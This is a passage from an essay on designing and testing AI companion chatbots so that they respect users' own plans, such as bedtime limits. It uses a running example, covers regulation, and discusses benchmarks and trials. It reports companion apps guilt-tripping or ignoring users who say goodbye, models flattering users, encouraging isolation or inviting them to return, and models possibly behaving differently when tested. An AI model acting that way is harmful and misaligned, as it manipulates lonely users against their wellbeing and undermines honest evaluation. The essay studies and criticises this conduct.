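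It is less obvious why Sunday's decision should count for more. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He signs a document giving it away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she could plausibly feel bound to refuse, because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her.

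The nobleman's ideals changed for good, but Nora will probably want her limit back by Wednesday. That makes keeping to her plan tonight easier to defend, because she will soon be back in the frame of mind in which she made it and can then object to how the companion applied it. If she asks for a later limit on three Sundays in a row, she has changed her mind, and the companion has no obligation to follow her older plan.

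The stakes also depend on what she asks for. Another hour of chat would lose her some sleep, but she can't take back a cutting message to her sister. A companion that lets her stay up could still suggest holding the message until morning.

### When an interruption is worth it

Interrupting Nora helps on nights when she would regret staying and harms her on nights when she would be glad she stayed. Let r be the share of late nights she would regret, L her loss from staying on those nights, and G her gain from staying on the others. Suppose a response gets her to stop on a share s of the nights she would regret and a share t of the others, and annoys her by k each time. It is better than complying if:

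r × s × L > (1 − r) × t × G + k

The table uses invented figures, with L = 2, G = 4 and going to bed worth 0.

| Response | s | t | k | Average value if she would regret 70% of late nights | Average value if she would regret 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.60 |
| Remind | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.56 |
| Delay | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.36 |
| Close | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

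A delay is best for the user who regrets most of her late nights, and complying is best for the one who regrets fewer than half. Closing the conversation is best only when a user would regret more than about 78% of her late nights, because it also stops the ones she wouldn't regret. That threshold already rests on the favorable assumption that a lock never annoys her. In practice, a lock would also stop fewer of the nights she regrets, because she can open another chatbot.

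Asking the user a question can work better than a fixed reminder, because her answer may show that something has happened that she didn't foresee when she made her plan on Sunday, such as a quarrel with her sister on the phone. But if any answer lets her keep talking, she will soon learn to give one without thinking. A reminder can also turn into nagging, so the companion should give it once, in her own words, and then drop the subject.

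### Ulysses and the mast

Nora can settle some of these conflicts in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). For Elster, people bind themselves when they make one decision now so that they are more likely to carry out another later, by setting up something outside their own minds. Nora would be binding herself if she set a lock for half past eleven, rather than just privately resolving to stop then.

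The wax in the crew's ears keeps Ulysses from persuading them to untie him. A language model reads everything Nora writes, and she may be able to persuade it to let her stay, so the lock should be an ordinary timer that the conversation can't affect. The crew unties Ulysses once the ship has passed, and a bedtime lock should likewise open in the morning. Ulysses still gets to hear the song, and a locked companion could similarly let Nora leave a note for it to answer the next day, which gives her some of what she wanted without another hour awake. Unlike the crew, who had no reason to want Ulysses on the rocks, a company that earns more when Nora stays has a reason to make its lock easy to break.

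In psychiatry, a "Ulysses contract" is an arrangement in which a patient agrees in advance to treatment she expects to refuse during an episode of illness. Such contracts are controversial even though the patient may be unable to decide for herself during the episode. Nora at midnight is lonely and tired but can still make decisions, so there is less justification for holding her to a lock she agreed to earlier, and she should always have some way out of it.

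### Setting and lifting the limit

Nora should set the limit herself and choose how hard it is to lift. The companion could offer her three options: a reminder she can dismiss, a twenty-minute wait, or a lock that delays any loosening until the next day. Even with the lock, a stricter limit can start immediately, because she loses little if she regrets it by morning.

Fixed rules work badly on unusual nights. Two passes a month would let Nora stay up after a funeral or a quarrel without explaining herself to the companion, and having only two gives her a reason to save them. The limit should also expire after about four weeks unless she renews it on a calm afternoon. Otherwise she could still be following a plan she made before a breakup or a job change.

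### Crises and minors

A bedtime limit should not keep a suicidal user from getting help. Nora was thinking about sleep when she chose half past eleven, so locking her out during a crisis would not respect her plan. If she shows signs of danger, the app should replace the lock with a plain screen that offers crisis lines, a way to reach someone she trusts and brief support. It should not bring back the usual character for an evening of chat, because users would then learn that expressing despair reopens the app, and a companion trained to prolong sessions could learn to encourage despair.

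For minors, a parent usually sets the limit. The child may never have agreed to it, so it can't be justified as self-binding. It is justified instead by the ordinary case for protecting people whose judgement is still developing. A 16-year-old can also have considered views about how she spends her evenings, and a parent who lets her propose the limit gives her some practice in planning for herself.

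### What the developers have written

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document about how Claude should behave. It asks Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, her deeper goals, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her long-term wellbeing. It accepts the kind of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve. By that test, Nora's wish to ring her sister is a reason for her companion not to keep offering comfortable conversation instead.

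The same document warns against lecturing people or being condescending about their ability to make their own decisions. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Briefly reminding her of the plan and then continuing the conversation seems to fit this guidance better than saying nothing about the plan or imposing a lock she didn't ask for.

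Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement in Claude over giving it strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. A self-imposed limit like Nora's is better treated as a rule, because she wants it to hold even when she argues against it. Askell and colleagues allow for such rules, which they think make most sense where mistakes are very costly, where judgement may not be robust, or where the lack of a commitment would invite manipulation.

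In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also treats daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign of usefulness, so it still relies partly on retention.

In the statement, OpenAI also introduced break reminders during long sessions. A pop-up reads "is this a good time for a break?" with the buttons "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The reminder leaves the decision to Nora at midnight and doesn't mention anything she decided earlier. OpenAI said ChatGPT should help people think through serious personal decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, and not give them an answer.

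Writing down an aim for a model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, as the GPT-4o update showed. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to their document.

### Goodbyes and relationships that never end

Saying good night should be an easy case, because when Nora tries to leave at half past eleven, her plan and her present wish agree. A companion that tries to keep her serves neither. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how companion apps respond to a farewell. A GPT model played a human user and, after the companion's fourth reply, sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The study collected 200 responses from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz.

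Two people read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies implied that the user was hurting the companion by leaving. Others pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user had never said goodbye. The manipulative replies appeared even though the conversations were too short for a relationship to have formed. A program played the user, so this part of the research shows how the apps behave but not how many lonely people would have stayed.

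Knox and colleagues describe a similar problem over months and years. Human friendships often fade when someone moves away or changes jobs, but a companion can remain available indefinitely, so the relationship has no natural end. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it, and cite reports of users who felt guilt and shame at the idea of "abandoning" theirs. Some companions had made this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid.

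Designing the companion to die would be a poor solution. Children in the 1990s were distressed when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died of neglect. But some well-kept Tamagotchis found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy ending like this could make parting easier. Their paper proposes hypotheses about causes without testing them, so nobody yet knows whether such an ending would work with an adult's companion. A happy ending might also replace one fiction about the companion's feelings with another. A plainer ending for Nora would be to agree at the start that the evening conversations are for getting back in touch with her sister, and to review them once the sisters are talking again.

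### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators must tell users the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users in danger to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

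According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the law would have required operators to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally, but the enacted text has no such requirement. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a second law, SB 1119, will impose time limits for minors and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

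China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, apply much more of this to adults. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated them in full as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 8 bans pandering to users so much that it causes emotional dependence and damages their real relationships. Article 18 requires providers to remind users of any age, after every two hours of continuous use, to watch their time. On the farewell problem, Article 19 requires providers to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids them to hold the user back by continuing the conversation.

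Article 13 requires providers to intervene when a user's life is clearly in danger and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services. If Nora lived in China and had chatted without a break since ten, she would get a reminder just after midnight, half an hour after her own limit. As an adult in California, she would get no reminder under SB 243.

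Broad duties can lead companies to remove more than the rules require. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes how Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, responded by closing user-built personas with ten days' notice. Some users lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives. The measures did not ban such characters for adults, but the companies apparently found it safer to remove them than to work out which ones caused dependence. Just Security also notes that the safety assessment providers must file has no separate category for emotional dependence.

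In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University writes that American law mostly leaves the form of an artificial relationship to the user and steps in for extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. Xin based this comparison on the draft of the Chinese measures.

### The charge of paternalism

The strongest objection holds even if Nora makes mistakes. She is an adult spending her own evening in a way that harms nobody else. The company knows her only through messages and a few survey answers, and it makes money from her. She can disagree if the company says that stopping is good for her, but if it says that she really wants to stop, it treats her disagreement as a symptom of loneliness, and nothing she says at midnight can count against its view. A system built to follow her reflective preference could therefore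 leave her with less say than one that openly told her what to do.

The objection is stronger if people must discover their values by living. John Stuart Mill defended "experiments in living" in *On Liberty* (1859), partly because nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit them. On this view, Nora may not yet have a reflective preference about late conversations for the companion to follow. She finds out what she prefers by staying up, being tired, and seeing whether she would do it again. A companion that holds her to Sunday's plan keeps her from learning whether the plan was wrong.

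Self-imposed limits answer part of the first complaint, because Nora decides on the interruption and can change it. They don't justify a company inferring a limit from her behaviour and enforcing it. Mill's discussion of danger helps show when intervention is justified. He thought that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a stranger may seize him and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk of harm, the stranger should warn him and let him choose.

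A reminder or a question leaves the choice to Nora, while a lock she didn't ask for treats her like the man who doesn't know about the bridge. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. A company could try to use that last exception to justify a lock whenever a user is lonely at midnight. Nora is better placed to judge when it applies to her, and on Sunday she can choose a lock for work nights and only a reminder for Saturdays.

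The argument from discovery also sets conditions for companions that never interrupt. An experiment teaches Nora something only if she can see its results and end it when she likes. She learns little about her taste for late conversations if the companion flatters her to keep her talking or makes her feel cruel for going to bed. A developer who accepts this argument should let her break her plans without reproach, show her afterwards how those nights turned out, and make leaving easy. If she decides after a month of late Tuesdays that she wants to keep them, she can change the limit.

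## Testing whether the new objective works

A developer who has trained a companion on delayed ratings and users' own limits can test whether it serves people better than the old companion, which was built for engagement. The test has four steps: define success and failure in advance, check the companion's behaviour in simulated conversations, run a randomised trial over several weeks, and keep a group of users on the old system after release. Simulations are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they can't show how the companion affects people.

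### Success and failure, defined in advance

The developer should choose one main outcome before seeing any data. With six independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold for each, a companion that changed nothing would still seem to change at least one of them about 26% of the time.

The main outcome is delayed endorsement, and it is better to measure it among everyone who started the trial than only among those still using the companion. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users endorse their use. If the new version drives away 200 of the other 400, endorsement among the remaining users rises to 75%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The question therefore has to make sense to people who have stopped, such as "Are you glad about the part the companion played in your week, even if it played none?"

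The failure conditions should cover harms that endorsement may not reflect. For example, the developer might reject the new objective if the results can't rule out a fall of 0.06 standard deviations in wellbeing or human contact, however much endorsement has risen. That rule offers some protection against a companion that raises endorsement by changing what users want.

### Goals that change during the test

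In the first week, Nora wants to get back in touch with her sister. By the sixth week, they talk every Sunday, and Nora wants help preparing for a job interview. A test that still measured her progress in reconnecting with her sister would count the later weeks as failures. Mitchell and colleagues note that most metrics for language models cannot represent preferences that adapt.

The developer can instead set a fixed rule for updating the goals. Each Sunday, Nora marks every goal as kept, finished, changed or dropped, and gives a reason. The developer then scores the companion against both her first-week goals and her current ones. If the two scores differ, the developer can use the comparison group to help explain why. Suppose 30% of people with the new companion drop the goal of seeing more of their friends, compared with 12% of people with the old one. Moves, breakups and new jobs should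 affect both groups about equally, so the new companion probably caused most of the 18-point difference.

The timing of messages also matters. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with one who mentions them in ten weekly sessions. The second pattern may indicate a higher risk, even though the amount of text may be similar. They also warn against relying on a model to estimate a user's psychological state from their messages, because someone who never mentions a problem may still have it. The developer therefore needs questionnaires as well as chat logs.

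### Simulated conversations

Several automated tests now cover companionship. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) identified typical behaviours in Reddit users' accounts of their AI companions and used three language models to generate 368 prompts showing those behaviours. In one prompt, the user thanks the AI for being the only one who truly understands them. Another language model assesses whether each reply encourages companionship, for instance through flattery or claims to have feelings, or maintains boundaries, such as by suggesting human contact.

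All four models in the original test, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries. These are 2025 models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The test also used only one judge and one reply per prompt. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reuses its measures with three judges, and all three chose different labels in only about 1.6% of judgements.

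HumaneBench tests whether models protect users' attention, choices and relationships, among other things. In *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, Rumage (2025) describes the first results, from 15 models in 800 scenarios. All 15 behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. When the testers instructed them to disregard people's wellbeing, only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably.

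The broadest results for newer models come from Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They adapted criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench, and tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. On the HumaneBench criteria, the figures were 64.4% and 34.0%. On a benchmark of emotional dependence, they were 62.8% and 35.0%. The best model on that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided the undesirable behaviours 59.7% of the time.

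| Undesirable behaviour | Conversations in which models avoided it |
|---|---|
| Inviting the user to continue or come back | 1.7% |
| Using pet names or endearments | 13.3% |
| Encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Flattering or praising excessively | 36.7% |

Each criterion had 60 conversations, and the AI invited the user to continue or return in all but one of the 60 that tested for this. The simulated users often pushed hard for a bad reply, so these rates don't show how common such replies are in ordinary use. One simulated user felt unheard by a sister and pressed Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare itself with her, and the model called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

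A more realistic simulated user makes such tests more useful. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 AI agents in Chinese and English, using a simulated user trained partly on real users' messages. The simulated user reveals more only when the companion has earned it, and withdraws when lectured or rushed. In one example, a woman who is afraid of getting married stops confiding after the warmest-sounding reply, which tells her that her fear is normal and that the couple will be happy. Agents built for role-play ranked near the bottom. For crises, Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test of 300 suicide-related role-plays that 50 clinicians designed.

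These benchmarks don't test whether a companion follows the user's own plans. The developer can test this with matched pairs of simulated users. Both users send the same message at midnight, but only one has set a limit of 11:30 p.m. A companion that follows reflective preferences should treat them differently. Further pairs could test whether the companion drops a plan the user has withdrawn, lets her say goodnight, and avoids bringing up her sister when they are discussing a recipe.

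### What a benchmark score predicts

Nobody knows how well these scores predict what happens to users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their measures as proxies and say that passing a test of support for users' agency doesn't show that people become more autonomous. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of warm and cool models ended with the same average emotional health, even though the models behaved very differently. Users' attachment did differ between the models, so a score might predict one outcome but not another.

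The scores also contain measurement error. On four HumaneBench criteria, the automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases, but pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

The developer could randomly assign people to versions with different scores to see whether higher scores lead to more delayed endorsement. Until someone does this, the tests are more useful for rejecting bad versions than for certifying good ones. The developer should also keep some scenarios out of training, since a model trained on all of them could learn to pass the tests without behaving better in other situations.

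### A randomised trial over weeks

The most informative trial would have three groups. The first keeps the old companion, the second gets the old companion plus the limits and reminders, and the third gets the companion trained on the new objective, with the same limits and reminders. Everyone answers the same survey questions, because just being asked on Sunday what she wants may help Nora. If the second and third groups do equally well, the developer may not need to retrain the model.

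The trial should last at least a month. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, 110 companion users talked once a week to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. Their view of it began to resemble their view of their own companion only in the third week. This suggests that researchers without access to a commercial app can use their own chatbot if they give people time to get used to it.

The developer should record six outcomes:

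- Delayed endorsement, from everyone who started the trial.
- Liking, from ratings straight after conversations.
- Wanting, from urges to return, sadness at losing access and failed attempts to cut down.
- Human contact, from the time people spend with others in person or on calls.
- Wellbeing, from standard questionnaires before, during and after the trial.
- Quitting, including why people left and whether they are glad they did.

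People who quit should still be counted in the group they started in, and the developer should contact them outside the app. *Living with AI Companions* followed up users of Character.AI after about a year, and 108 of the 439 who answered had stopped using it.

The outcomes mean more in combination than separately. The table compares the new companion with the old one.

| Pattern | Endorsement | Liking | Wanting | Human contact and wellbeing | Use and quitting |
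|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Higher | Similar or higher | Similar or lower | Similar or higher | Either direction |
| Harmless loss of use | Similar | Similar | Lower | Similar or higher | Less use, and those who quit are glad |
| Dependence | Any | Lower | Higher | Often lower | More use, or failed attempts to quit |
| Possible preference influence | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower contact | More use, and users drop earlier goals |
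| A worse companion | Lower | Lower | Lower | Similar | More quitting, with regret |

Since averages can hide harm to a few users, the developer should also check the results separately for heavy users and for people who were lonely when the test began.

### How many people the trial needs

The difference of 0.06 standard deviations in the failure rule is about the size of the gap in emotional health that Kirk and colleagues found between people who discussed feelings and people who discussed policy. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, it is 1.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the formula behind the earlier rule of thumb gives:

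people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² ≈ 4,400

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. The developer can reduce the number by measuring people before the trial, because much of the spread in final scores comes from differences that already existed. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting scores multiplies the requirement by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51:

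4,400 × 0.51 ≈ 2,200

The same 2,200 people per group would give the developer about an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.06 if the new companion really makes no difference. These figures are for people who finish the study. *Living with AI Companions* began with 1,182 people and kept 37% of them for a year. At that rate, the developer would have to recruit about 5,900 people per group. Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that arises if the people who drop out differ between groups.

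A small developer with 500 users could put 250 in each of two groups. Even with good baseline measurements, that trial would reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 standard deviations or larger. Finding no significant difference would be weak evidence of safety, so the developer should report the range of effects consistent with the data.

A small developer can measure effects that appear by the next day by randomising evenings instead of people. Each night, the app would decide at random whether the companion mentions Nora's limit, and the next day she would say whether she was glad about the evening. Two hundred users would provide up to 5,600 evenings in four weeks, and each user would serve as her own comparison. This design can't detect slow changes such as growing dependence, because each person experiences both versions. To detect those changes, small developers would have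 to pool their trials or rely on larger ones.

Even a trial with 2,200 people per group is too small to detect rare harms. If a serious harm affects one user in 10,000 during the trial, a group that size has an 80% chance of containing no cases. Seeing none would rule out only rates above about one in 730. To detect a doubling from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the developer would need about 235,000 people per group. It is more practical to test dangerous situations in simulations, investigate each serious incident, and watch for more common warning signs, such as users reporting that they can't stop.

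### Monitoring after release

After release, the developer can keep a random 5% of users on the old system for several months. Both groups experience the same holidays, news and seasons, so comparing them gives better evidence about the companion than comparing this month with last year. With 100,000 users and complete survey answers, this comparison would reliably detect differences as small as about 0.04 standard deviations. If only a quarter of users answered, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be about 0.08, before allowing for bias in who answers.

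The group on the old system should still receive every safety fix. Because the developer believes this group has the worse companion, the plan should include an end date and the criteria for ending the comparison early. Each later update needs its own simulated tests, because a new version can undo any improvement measured in the trial.

### Auditing a companion from outside

Outside researchers usually can't assign users to different versions, but they can study transcripts. Chu, Wu and colleagues (June 2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to about 47,000 conversation turns in *When Chatbots Accommodate*. Users had donated 98 conversations with Character.AI and 47 with Replika. Another 386 came from the four-week study in *How AI Companionship Develops*, whose generic chatbot ran on GPT-4.1.

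A language model sorted users' messages into five states, such as internal distress or asking for help, and replies into seven kinds, such as advice or a follow-up question. For each platform, the method then looked for a set of rewards that would best explain which replies followed which states. It assumes that the chance of a reply rises with its expected long-run value, Q:

P(reply | user's state) ∝ e^Q(state, reply)

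If a question has a Q value 0.7 higher than advice, for example, the chatbot is about twice as likely to ask the question.

When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because the data mixed many user-made characters. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1's chance of asking a distressed user a follow-up question fell by roughly 7 to 8 percentage points a week. When the distress was internal, GPT-4.1 increasingly set boundaries or referred users elsewhere.

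This is useful evidence about behaviour, and testing single replies would have missed the change over time. But Chu and colleagues state that the method can't recover a platform's training objective. The inferred rewards describe the combined effect of the model, its hidden instructions and its safety filters. Overall, the method predicted new replies about as well as counting how often each kind of reply followed each state, though it did better where data were scarce.

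Replika's questions are hard to interpret because a company might reward questions either for helping distressed people think or for keeping people talking, and the transcripts could look the same. A fall in GPT-4.1's questions also does not show that its users were worse off.

An auditor can learn more by running an experiment. She could open many test accounts, set an 11 p.m. limit on half of them, and send the same messages from all of them at midnight. If the companion responded to both halves alike, she could reject the company's claim that the companion acts on users' limits. If it responded differently, she would know that it responds to limits, but not whether the company had trained it to do so or had added an instruction that the company could delete the next day.
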